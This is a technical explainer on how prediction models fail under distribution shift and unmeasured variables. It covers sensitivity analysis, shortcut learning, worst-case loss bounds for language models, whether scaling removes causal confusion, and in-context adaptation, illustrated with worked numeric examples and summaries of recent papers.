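The researchers trained on 2019 data and tested on 2021 data in nine states. Average accuracy was 69.8% with the extracted features, 68.8% with all three original features and 69.2% with education alone. All three original features did best in California, Florida, New York and North Carolina, while the extracted features did best in Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania and tied with education alone in Texas. The pandemic was a real shift, which makes this a more demanding test than one on resampled data, but the researchers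 chose a small set of features to make the effect easier to see.

### Choosing features for each new population

A feature can be worth including in the model at one site but not at another. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) presents a method, EACS, that chooses the features separately for each new environment. EACS first fits a predictor for every candidate set of features on the pooled training data. It then records how well each predictor does in each training environment, along with a summary of that environment's features, such as their averages, spreads and correlations. Another model uses these records to learn which predictor to use for which summary. In a new environment, EACS needs only a batch of feature data, without outcomes, to choose a predictor.

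In the hint example, such a summary would help distinguish a noisier pretest from a wider range of prior knowledge. Both spread out the pretest scores, but only the wider range of knowledge also spreads out the hint counts. If some training schools had unreliable pretests, EACS could learn to drop the pretest when only its scores are more spread out and keep it when the hint counts are too.

Different shifts can produce the same change in the features. If the proxy is the only recorded sign of the hidden cause, a wider spread in the proxy could mean either that the hidden cause varies more, which makes the proxy more useful, or that the proxy has become noisier, which makes it less useful. Zuo and Wang show that no rule based only on the features can choose correctly in both cases. A developer would need other information, such as knowledge of which changes are plausible or some outcomes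 from the new site.

They compared EACS with a contextual predictor, which uses the summary to adjust the weight on every feature. In the hint example, a contextual predictor could move from 0.33H + 2.67W to 0.6H + 1.6W, while EACS could only keep or drop features, or average the fixed predictors. The table gives mean squared error on two real datasets. One is used to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather measurements, with each day as an environment. The other is used to predict the logarithm of income, with the US states and Puerto Rico as environments.

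| Method | Bicycle rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

EACS had about 4% less error than ordinary regression for bicycle rentals and 0.4% less for income, and the contextual predictor did better than EACS on both. Zuo and Wang also tried an invariance method on the bicycle data, which rejected all four weather measurements and had an error of 47.44.

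The contextual predictor's flexibility hurts its accuracy when a new environment lies outside the range of the training data. For income prediction, both methods first learned their own summaries of each state. When the researchers replaced these with a fixed list of statistics, the error of EACS rose only to 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's error nearly doubled to 1.1792. Most of that increase came from Alaska, whose statistics were far from those of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for ordinary regression.

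## How can one estimate the harm from a variable nobody measured?

Developers can look for a hidden variable's effects even if they have no measurement of it or proxy for it. If their data come from several sites, they can fit the model at each site and compare the slopes on a feature. In the worked example with hints, the slope was −1 at the school where prior knowledge varied widely (v = 1) and +1/3 at the school where it varied little (v = 0.2). With only 25 students from each school, the difference between the slopes would have a standard error of about 0.5, so the check would probably detect it. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual methods for building a model from pooled data ignore such differences.

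Equal slopes across sites are only weak evidence against a hidden confounder, because the hidden variable may have the same distribution at every site. Unequal slopes may also have another cause, such as a different exam at one site. Karlsson and Krijthe's test therefore models both how the feature arises at each site and how it relates to the outcome, then checks whether the two sets of parameters vary together.

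Developers can also test the whole model on a site it was not trained on. In internal-external cross-validation, they leave out one hospital, repeat every model-building step on the others, and test the resulting model on the hospital they left out. They repeat this for each hospital. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* prefers this method to a single split by region.

Two of the usual measures detect different kinds of failure. The calibration slope is the slope of a line fitted to predict actual outcomes from the model's predictions, and it should be 1. At the school where v = 0.2, the old hint model would have a slope of −1/3, and the negative sign shows the reversal. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average outcome with the average prediction. If average prior knowledge rises by one unit and its spread stays the same, the calibration slope remains 1, but scores average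 two points higher than predicted.

*Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports such a test of a model that predicts harm to babies who grow too slowly in the womb. The calibration slope averaged 0.95 and was consistent across hospitals. But chance did not explain 83.4% of the variation in calibration-in-the-large, which was mostly due to one hospital. The researchers suggest that this hospital's small sample may be the reason, but the 83.4% figure already allows for chance, so the hospital's patients may also have had a different underlying risk.

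A model that passes this test can still fail in a setting unlike any in the data, as *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* notes. A model would also pass by using a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as detecting the chest tube instead of the collapsed lung. The test requires outcomes from the held-out site, but a random sample of 100 cases is enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about eight percentage points.

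### Breaking the usual pairing

A crossed test, which pairs a cue with an outcome it rarely or never accompanied in training, can expose a shortcut that all the available sites share. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used crossed tests on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model should use the instruction to decide which task to do. But if the camera or background differs between the recordings of two tasks, the model can identify the task from the image and ignore the instruction.

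In one experiment, a real robot had to place a cup on the left or right, as instructed. In the training demonstrations, purple cups always went left and green cups always went right. In a harder version, the demonstrations with purple cups also had a blue towel in the background. The researchers then reversed the pairings, for example by telling the robot to put a green cup on the left. They recorded how often the robot succeeded and how often it instead attempted the task paired with those visual cues in training.

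| Cue in training | Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, crossed | Followed the cue, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With both cues, the two models were perfect on the usual pairings, so an ordinary test could not have distinguished them. In the crossed test, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cue in every trial, while SmolVLA followed the instruction in nearly half. Both were trained on the same demonstrations but used different versions of the underlying vision-language model. Each row comes from one trained model, with 40 trials per type of pairing, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

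A low score on a crossed test doesn't prove that a model used the shortcut. In a simulated task where the cue was the camera angle, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 62% on the usual pairings to 10% on the crossed ones, but it never attempted the task that matched the cue. The unfamiliar combination apparently disrupted its movements. π0's success rate fell from 70% to 0%, and it followed the cue 99% of the time. Recording the type of each error, as well as the number of errors, helps distinguish reliance on a shortcut from disrupted movement.

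Gerigk and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. They added a classifier to identify the task from the image, and trained the visual part of the model to make this classifier fail. π0's success on crossed tests rose to 48%, and it stopped following the cue. A related model, π0.5, improved in only two of three training runs, and its success on the usual pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers set the strength of this intervention partly by success on crossed tests, which a developer who had not yet found the cue could not do.

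Crossed tests can miss a cue that nobody suspects. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that neural networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't. Their audit compares the image regions that matter most to the suspect model, a model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict sex. If the suspect model relies on the same regions as the sex predictor, it may be using sex as a shortcut. The audit can work even if nobody can see the cue, but the dataset must record the patients' sex.

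Crossed tests are also easier with objects than with people. A researcher can put a towel behind a cup, but can't give a well-prepared student the habits of a poorly prepared one. Finding well-prepared students who already have those habits requires a record of preparation, which is the missing information.

### How strong would the hidden variable have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how strongly an unseen variable would have to be related to the feature and the outcome to overturn a result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite the omitted-variable formula so that the answer doesn't depend on the hidden variable's units. Let p be the share of the feature's variation that the hidden variable explains, and q the share it explains of the variation in the outcome that remains once the model has used the feature. If the model has other features, both shares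 refer to what those features leave unexplained. The size of the bias is then

√(q × p / (1 − p)) × S

where S is the standard deviation of the model's errors divided by that of the feature. A reader can calculate S from a published regression by multiplying the slope's standard error by the square root of the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of cases minus the number of fitted weights.

In the hint example at v = 1, the errors have variance 8 and the hint counts have variance 2, so S is 2. Prior knowledge explains half the variation in hint counts (p = 0.5) and all the remaining variation in scores (q = 1). The bias is therefore 2, which is the difference between the fitted slope of −1 and the true effect of +1.

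A developer who has only hint counts and scores doesn't know p or q, but can calculate how large the two shares would have to be, if they were equal, to reduce the estimated slope to zero. Cinelli and Hazlett call this the robustness value. Here the value is 39%, because √(0.39 × 0.39 / 0.61) × 2 is about 1. The developer then has to judge whether both shares could be that large for an unrecorded variable. A teacher might well think they could be for prior knowledge.

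The robustness value is a measure for causal estimates, so it only partly shows how a slope might change in a new population. In this example, the slope adjusted for prior knowledge, +1, is also the best slope at a school where prior knowledge doesn't vary. A high robustness value is therefore some reassurance that the slope would keep its sign if the confounder stopped varying. It doesn't bound how far the slope could move in the other direction, towards −3, as prior knowledge varies more.

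#### Comparing the unseen variable with a measured one

Cinelli and Hazlett use the example of a survey of people from Darfur, in Sudan, about attacks on their villages in 2003 and 2004. After adjustment for village, gender and other characteristics, people whom the attackers had injured scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. The robustness value is 13.9%, which means a hidden variable could reduce this difference to zero if it explained 13.9% of the remaining variation in both attitudes and who was injured. If it explained all the remaining variation in attitudes, it would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variation in who was injured.

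To judge whether such a variable is plausible, the researchers compare it with gender. They argue that an unmeasured variable is unlikely to be more strongly related to injury than gender is, because the attacks were mostly indiscriminate within a village, except that the militia targeted women for sexual violence. A variable as strong as gender would have p = 1% and q = 12%. With S at about 0.65, the bias would be √(0.12 × 0.01 / 0.99) × 0.65, or about 0.023, which would reduce the estimate from 0.097 to about 0.075. A variable three times as strong would reduce the estimate to about 0.03.

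Cinelli and Hazlett show that this comparison can mislead if it uses the measured variable's own shares as p and q. They simulated a feature with no effect on the outcome, along with one measured and one hidden confounder of identical strength. Adjusting only for the measured one gave an estimated effect of 0.5. Using its shares as p and q implied that also adjusting for a hidden variable of the same strength would leave an effect of 0.31, but the correct answer was zero. This happens partly because the feature is a collider of the two confounders, so holding it fixed distorts the measured variable's apparent link to the outcome. The paper gives corrected formulas.

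Choosing a weak variable for comparison would make any result look robust, so the choice must be justified by knowledge of the subject. For the same reason, Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a general threshold for a high enough robustness value. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out in their guide to the *sensemakr* software that a larger sample does not reduce the bias.

### Estimating error without outcomes

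A developer usually cares more about a model's accuracy than about any one slope. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) estimates a model's error in a target population where features were measured but outcomes were not. The standard estimate assumes that the populations differ only by covariate shift. The paper's method relaxes this assumption with a single number, η. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method multiplies everyone's odds of the outcome by e^η, and the user checks how the estimated error changes as η varies. Knowing roughly how common the outcome is in the target population helps to narrow the range of plausible η values.

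This method can match the average pass rate but still rank the groups wrongly, as the two schools show. At School A, 50% of heavy hint users and 70% of other students passed. Suppose School B reports only that 80% of its students pass. Multiplying everyone's odds by about 2.14 reproduces that figure and implies pass rates of 68% for heavy users and 83% for the others. The true rates were 81% and 79%, a reversal that multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor can't produce.

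*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, allows more varied changes by letting the average outcome at each feature value move up or down by at most Γ. It then calculates how large Γ must be to reverse a conclusion. At School A, heavy hint users trail by 20 points, so a Γ of more than 10 points could reverse the order. The actual changes at School B were 31 points for heavy users and 9 for the others. To choose a plausible maximum, the paper relies on a finding by Jin and colleagues that concept shift is typically no larger than covariate shift. That rule would fail at the school with stricter marking, where hint counts didn't change.

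### A worst-case bound for language models

With text, a model can also lose information that is on the page, because software must convert the text into numbers, called its representation, before analysing it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes differences between populations that the representation captures from those it misses. The representation can miss facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, as well as facts that a human reader would notice but the conversion discards.

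Standard methods adjust only for what the representation captures. Lin and colleagues build on one that estimates a model's loss, a measure of its error, in a target population without labels. It weights each training text by how many times more common texts with that representation are in the target population than in the training data. It also trains a helper model to predict the loss from the representation. The estimate is the average predicted loss on the target texts plus the weighted average of the helper's errors on the training texts. This "doubly robust" estimate is right if either the weights or the helper is right, as long as the representation captures every relevant difference between the two populations.

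Suppose someone could repeat the calculation with the omitted variables included. For each training text, both the predicted loss and the weight would change. The error in the original estimate is the average product of these two changes. Since each change averages zero, that product equals their correlation times the typical size of each. This leads to the bound:

worst-case target loss = estimated target loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

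| Term | Meaning | Can the data show it? |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error when the helper predicts the loss | Yes |
| ν | Typical size of the weights, which is 1 if the representation finds no difference between the populations | Yes |
| C_Y | How much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the loss; its square is the share of σ² they explain | No |
| C_D | How much they would change the weights; its square is the proportional increase in ν² | No |
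| ρ | The correlation between the changes in predicted loss and in weight | No |

The paper defines ρ as the square of this correlation, but the formula requires the correlation itself. The omitted variables cause harm only if all three unknown terms are nonzero. C_D is zero if the variables are equally common in both populations, and C_Y is zero if they don't affect the loss.

In an invented example, a model misjudges every sarcastic review and no others, and the representation can't detect sarcasm. Sarcastic reviews make up 20% of the training population and 50% of the target population, which otherwise look the same. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the standard estimate of the target loss is 0.2. The helper predicts 0.2 for every review, so σ is 0.4, and ν is 1. Sarcasm explains the loss completely, so C_Y is 1. The correct weights are 2.5 for sarcastic reviews and 0.625 for the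 rest, which gives C_D = 0.75, and ρ is 1. The bound is therefore 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, which equals the true loss. Guessing 0.3 for the product of the three unknown terms (C_Y, C_D and ρ) would give a bound of 0.32, and guessing 1.5 would give 0.8.

#### Altered mathematics problems

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, using competition problems from the MATH dataset and altered versions from *MATH-Perturb* (2025). Simple alterations leave the solution method intact, while hard ones change the problem so that the original method no longer works. For example, a simple alteration might change a question about seating five people in a row to one about six people. A hard one might seat the five people around a circular table, which reduces the number of arrangements from 120 to 24 if rotations count as the same.

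The standard estimate was too optimistic for both kinds of alteration, and more so for the hard ones. The researchers knew GPT-4.1's true performance, so they could increase the product ρ·C_Y·C_D until the bound matched it. They treated the resulting value as an upper limit on the strength of the omitted variables. They repeated this with six representations: two based on word lists, three from older language models and one from GPT-4.1.

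With every representation, the omitted variables appeared much stronger for the hard alterations. GPT-4.1's representation gave the lowest upper limit on those problems. It also had a much larger ν, which means it showed a difference between the original and altered problems, while most of the others showed almost none. The inferred strength is the remaining performance gap divided by σ × ν, so a larger ν lowers it even if the gap stays the same.

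#### Training against the worst case

Developers can also train a model to minimise the bound. Lin and colleagues first tried this on Amazon reviews, with musical instruments as the training population and office products as the target. They generated an artificial "helpfulness" score from ten word-category features, then hid a random selection of those features from the model in each of 100 runs. Having created the scores, they could calculate the true strength of the omitted variables and use it in training. The new method's advantage over standard adjustment grew with the strength of the omitted variables.

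The true strength is unknown in real data, so the researchers tried 11 values of the product, starting at zero, which is equivalent to standard adjustment. In EmoBank, annotators rated sentences by how positive they seemed. The model was trained on sentences their writers meant to be positive and applied to sentences their writers meant to be negative. The improvement over standard adjustment was greatest when the product was about 0.8 and declined at higher values. For a model trained to detect hate speech on Reddit and applied to Gab, another social media site, the improvement was greatest when the product was about 0.06.

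Lin and colleagues infer that unmeasured variables account for much of the shift in EmoBank but little of the shift between Reddit and Gab. The EmoBank result fits how they built that test, since writers' intentions are only partly visible in the text. The Reddit and Gab result fits too, since the Reddit comments came from communities whose users were probably similar to Gab's.

Part of the EmoBank gain may have another explanation. In the paper's bound for regression and classification, ν also depends on the size of the model's outputs, so minimising the bound pushes predictions towards zero. If the ratings kept their original five-point scale, this would lower the predictions, which would help on more negative sentences whatever the hidden variable was. A comparison with ordinary shrinkage, which penalises large weights, would test this, but the experiment compared the method only with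 standard adjustment and no adjustment. The push towards zero also helps explain why too much pessimism reduces accuracy, since a very large penalty makes the model predict nearly the same value for everyone.

#### Choosing the strength

The user has to choose the product ρ·C_Y·C_D, and its best values in these two experiments differed by more than tenfold. The researchers found those values by testing on labelled target data. When such labels are unavailable, they suggest benchmarking, in which a developer hides some measured features, or compares the current representation with a richer one, and calculates how strong the difference is. In the experiments on real data, the richer representation came from the language model MPNet. The benchmark is only as relevant as the features it uses, because an unmeasured variable may be stronger than anything the developer can hide.

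The populations must also overlap, meaning that any kind of text found in the target population has some chance of appearing in the training population. Empath, one of the word-list representations, gave a large negative estimate of ν² on the hard mathematics problems. Since ν² is an average of squares, it can't be negative, so the estimate was invalid. Lin and colleagues think this may indicate a severe lack of overlap.

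### Is changed problem logic an omitted variable?

Lin and colleagues count the changed logic of the hard problems as an omitted variable. It fits their definition because it affects GPT-4.1's errors, differs between the two sets of problems and is missing from most of the representations. A student's prior knowledge is absent from the hint data, so fixing the prediction requires a new measurement, such as a pretest. But the logic of a mathematics problem is in its text, and GPT-4.1 received the whole text. The logic is missing only from the representation used to estimate the loss, so a better representation could include it without any new data.

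The overlap condition is another difficulty. *MATH-Perturb* attributes failures on the hard problems partly to models applying a learned method where it no longer works. If the omitted variable is whether the original method works, its value is "yes" for every original problem and "no" for every hard one. The correct weights would then be infinite, so no finite C_D could describe them. A broader variable, such as the number of steps a solution needs, could overlap between the two sets, but it would no longer identify what the alterations changed.

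It is therefore reasonable to call changed logic an omitted variable when deciding how far to distrust an accuracy estimate, but this is less useful for finding out why a model fails. The hard problems test that more directly because they pair familiar wording with a different solution.

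## Do larger models and more varied data remove the problem?

A better model might learn to use the logic of a mathematics problem, because that logic is in the text. But a hint count is only weak evidence of what a student already knew, and a larger model can't add to that evidence. In the LessWrong post *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, Kirk and Krueger (2022) argue on similar grounds that some errors will remain however much the model and its training data grow. They question whether ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) of ever larger networks on a huge, fixed dataset is enough for generally capable AI.

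### Shorts, sunshine and ice cream

Their example is a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny. The model's data include the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. When the person wears shorts, the chance of buying ice cream is 90% on sunny days and 25% on other days. To complete the example, suppose that the person wears shorts on 60% of sunny days and 20% of other days, perhaps for exercise or because they have no clean trousers.

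| | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that are sunny | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Shorts days that are sunny | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Shorts days with ice cream | 83.5% | 57.5% | 73.8% |

A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns predicts 73.8%, which is too low for one town and too high for the other. A thousand times as much data would only make that estimate more precise.

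The post's formula weights the 90% and the 25% by how often the sun shines, which would give 41% for the cloudy town. The correct weight is the share of shorts days that are sunny, because shorts are evidence of sunshine. That share also depends on the climate, so the argument still holds with the correct weight.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) derives a similar result for language models that estimate how people will respond under different conditions. As the training data grow, the model's estimate for each condition approaches the average in the source population. If the target population has a different average, the squared difference between the two averages remains as extra error. For shorts days in the cloudy town, this extra error is (0.738 − 0.575)², or about 0.027.

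Including the target town in the training data isn't enough either. If one record in a hundred comes from the cloudy town and the rest from the sunny one, the model predicts 83% everywhere. If each record listed its town, the model could learn 83.5% for the sunny town and 57.5% for the cloudy one without any weather data. To predict well in a third town, it would still need records from that town or some other sign of its climate.

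Kirk and Krueger were most concerned about models that make decisions. A shop that used a model that predicts ice cream sales from how many people wear shorts might hand out shorts to sell more ice cream, but this would not increase sales. They thought this kind of confusion was likely to stop large models from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to stop them from becoming highly competent.

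### What the input reveals

Without labels for the environment, ordinary training cannot avoid this confusion when shorts are the only input. The post concludes that it never can, but large models usually receive much more input. A photograph of the person in shorts might also show sharp shadows, from which a model can infer the weather even though nobody has labelled it.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue like this helps:

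odds of sun given the input = odds of sun in that town × (chance of the input in sun ÷ chance of the input without sun)

The ratio in brackets measures how strong the clue is. For shorts it is 60% ÷ 20% = 3, which turns odds of 3 to 1 in the sunny town into 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 3 in the cloudy town into 1 to 1. If sharp shadows are 1,000 times as likely in sunshine, a photograph that shows them makes sun almost certain in both towns, so the right prediction is 90% in both despite their different climates.

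An untraceable variable has a ratio of 1, because any given input is equally likely under every value of the variable. Seeing the input therefore leaves the odds at their population value. A small network might overlook the shadows and effectively work with a ratio of 3, while a larger one learns to use the full 1,000, but no network can exceed the ratio in the data. Any model that sees only the hint count makes the same prediction for two students with the same count, however differently prepared they are. In the bell-curve version of the hint example at v = 1, no such model can have a mean squared error below 8.

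A moderately strong clue can make some predictions less stable across towns. Suppose people buy sunscreen on 80% of sunny shorts days and 5% of cloudy ones. On days with sunscreen, the correct predictions are 90% in the sunny town and 86% in the cloudy one, so the gap shrinks from 26 points to 4. On days without it, they are 68% and 36%, so the gap grows to 32 points.

The lower estimate that Lin and colleagues obtained for what GPT-4.1's representation omitted from the hard mathematics problems fits the recoverable case.

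Inferring a hidden variable helps only if the model has also learned what to predict for each value of that variable. The X-ray networks could identify almost perfectly which of their two training hospitals an image came from, but this didn't help them at a third hospital.

### When more training removes a shortcut

A model may also fail to use a recoverable variable because a shortcut predicts just as well in training. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) studied this in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, using a simulation of models that predict sound from video. Each "video" was a list of 32 numbers that encoded one of eight events and one of eight appearances, such as colours. The sound depended on the event and its distance, but not on the appearance. The researchers made the event's signal 0.6 times as strong as the appearance's, so the event was harder to read.

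In training, the appearance matched the event with probability ρ and was otherwise random, while in the test it was always random. The table gives an ordinary network's mean squared error on the test.

| Length of training | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
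| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Longer training removed nearly all the error due to the shortcut for ρ up to 0.95, and also at 0.99, but only after 6,000 steps. At ρ = 0.99, fewer than one training example in a hundred has a mismatched appearance. With 256 examples per step, that gives about 900 mismatches in 400 steps and about 13,000 in 6,000 steps.

At ρ = 1 there are no mismatches, so a network that uses the appearance and one that uses the event make the same prediction for every training example, and the training error can't distinguish between them. Extra training made the test error worse. The lack of improvement is more certain than the size of the increase, because the paper's main experiment with this simulation gave an error of 0.182 after 3,000 steps, which is higher than any figure in the table.

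Xu and colleagues also made the network 400 times larger, from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters, and the error rose from 0.173 to 0.184. They conclude that developers can't remove the shortcut by scaling up the model. But they varied the size only at ρ = 1, where the data don't distinguish the two rules, so the experiment doesn't show how size affects the error when there are some mismatches to learn from.

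Perfect correlation doesn't always produce a shortcut. Strengthening the event's signal from 0.2 to 4 at ρ = 1 reduced the test error from 0.263 to 0.003. The network used the event once it was easy to detect, although nothing in the training data required this.

A dataset can be varied overall and still have gaps. In another test, four of the eight events always had their matching appearance and the other four had random ones. The typical error was 0.049 for the first four and 0.0012 for the others. A dataset with millions of varied examples could still contain a few kinds of case in which the shortcut always works.

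The remedy that worked at ρ = 1 was to show the network the same event with a different appearance but the same sound, which cut the error from 0.183 to 0.001. A developer can do this only after identifying the feature that shouldn't matter. When each of four features was enough to identify the event, changing three of them didn't remove the shortcut.

The toy experiment used small networks that trained in minutes on invented data. The event was always present in the input, so the experiment did not test variables that leave no trace there. The researchers also tested MMAudio, a real model that generates sound for video. Turning the video grey changed the type of sound in 62% of trials, but random noise of the same magnitude changed it in 60%. The model was sensitive to disturbances in general, so the test could not show that it used colour as a shortcut.

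#### Larger models that play video games

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with models that learn to play video games by copying people. Its first experiment uses a simplified driving task in which the driver brakes whenever there is an obstacle, and a light shows whether the driver braked in the previous step. Since obstacles stay for several steps, the light predicts braking well, but a model that relies on it will brake at the wrong times. Deeper networks learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle.

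The training data make this possible. When an obstacle first appears, the driver brakes while the light is still off, and when it disappears, the driver stops braking while the light is still on. These moments correspond to the mismatched examples in the sound simulation.

Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of play. The models could predict the next action from the images or by continuing the previous actions. To measure how much the models relied on the images, the researchers replaced half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and recorded how much the predictions changed. Reliance on the images generally grew with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset. This measure doesn't show whether a model used the right part of the image, since a model that relied on a misleading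 background would also score highly. The experiment also tested only the recoverable case, because the input included both the images and the previous actions.

*YoCausal* (2026) reports a similar trend among models that generate video. Their ranking on tests of causal understanding correlated with their number of parameters (0.70) and their release date (0.62). Larger models may also have newer designs and better data, so the correlation with parameter count doesn't isolate the effect of size.

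### Learning about causes from text

People write a great deal about causes, so large language models can also learn about them from text. A model that has read that hot weather increases ice cream sales can advise the shop not to bother with shorts, even if the shop's records don't include the weather.

To correct the forecast, the model needs to have learned how the hidden variable works, and its input must also contain some fact about the new population. A model that has learned that struggling students ask for more hints can't work out from that alone how many students at School B are struggling. A note that the school admits students by examination would help, if the model used it.

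Models don't always use what they have learned about causes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave models including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of statistical relationships, along with either a request for an academic analysis of the causes or a practical request. The paper reports that the models' caution about causes depends on the type of request, and that a follow-up prompt to reconsider can restore it.

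Finding a cause that no text has described is harder. In *CausalGame* (2026), AI agents had to survive in games with hidden causal mechanisms. In one family of games, only two runs achieved the best possible survival, and both scored zero for causal reasoning, so the agents succeeded by trial and error. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% overall, 67.8% with a larger reasoning budget and 65.4% with the largest. Because these results concern longer reasoning by models from mid-2026, they don't show whether larger models or more training data would help.

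### Retraining on the new population

If a developer can easily retrain a model for each new population, the model may not need to work everywhere. With records of 100 shorts days in the cloudy town, the developer could estimate the town's 57.5% rate to within about ten percentage points. But retraining requires outcomes from the new population, and these may arrive too late, as in the asthma example.

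Kirk and Krueger point out that more ordinary training may replace one unreliable correlation with another. The retrained model would forecast well in the cloudy town until the climate changed, but it would still be useless for deciding whether to hand out shorts. To be useful for that decision, the model would need data from days when something unrelated to the weather, such as a coin toss, determined who wore them. Kirk and Krueger leave open whether fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after the main one, can remove the confusion.

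Some methods don't need a full set of new records. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) adapts a model using only the sizes and averages of some subgroups in the target population. In the ice cream example, one published figure for sales on shorts days would be enough.

*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, can adjust to a new hospital using only the local rate of resistance. It divides the predicted odds by the odds of resistance in the training data and multiplies the result by the local odds. A prediction of 40% becomes 64% if the resistance rate was 20% in the training data and is 40% locally. The correction assumes label shift, so it would not fix the hint counter.

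### Describing the new population in the prompt

Many current models can also adapt without retraining, by using information or examples in their input. A group of cases can reveal a hidden variable even when one case reveals little about it. With the habits assumed above, people wear shorts on 50% of days in the sunny town and 30% in the cloudy one, so a month of clothing records is a clue to the climate even without sales figures. The inference fails if people in the new town just like shorts more. Sales figures for 20 days when people wore shorts would be safer evidence, since about 17 of those days would include ice cream sales in the sunny town and about 12 in the cloudy one.

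A model can use such evidence only if it has learned that populations differ. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict how an environment will behave. They distinguish recognising an environment from learning a new one, and found that adaptation depends on long inputs and varied training environments. A model that sees many days from one town at a time can learn how towns differ, a benefit of varied data that the pooled average of 73.8% doesn't capture.

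Speech recognition is a favourable case because an accent is audible in the recording. *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (2026) found that all the models it tested could adapt to new speakers from examples in the input, but some could do so only when the examples were arranged in a particular way.

Results for language models are less reassuring. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models could form an internal representation of a new pattern in the prompt and still fail to use it. Even the strongest commercial reasoning models tested could not use such patterns reliably.

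*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested something closer to a change of population. The researchers kept a patient's current data fixed and changed only an earlier risk estimate in the prompt, from 10% to 90%, to see how far the model's new estimate moved. Some movement can be reasonable if the earlier estimate reflects information missing from the current data. But a model that gives the earlier estimate the wrong weight could also misuse a correct statement about local risk.

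A model may also give no sign that its examples come from the wrong population. TabPFN is a network that reads a table of cases with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new cases without retraining. A research review in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that TabPFN's accuracy drops without warning when the new cases differ from those in the table, and that a change in P(Y | X) is undetectable if P(X) stays the same. At the school with stricter marking, for example, the model would need some of the new test scores or a note about the marking to detect the change.

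None of these studies tests the hint problem directly. Such a test would give a current model School A's records and a description of School B's students, then compare its predictions with School B's results. Repeating the test with a false description would show whether the model had used the description or guessed well without it.
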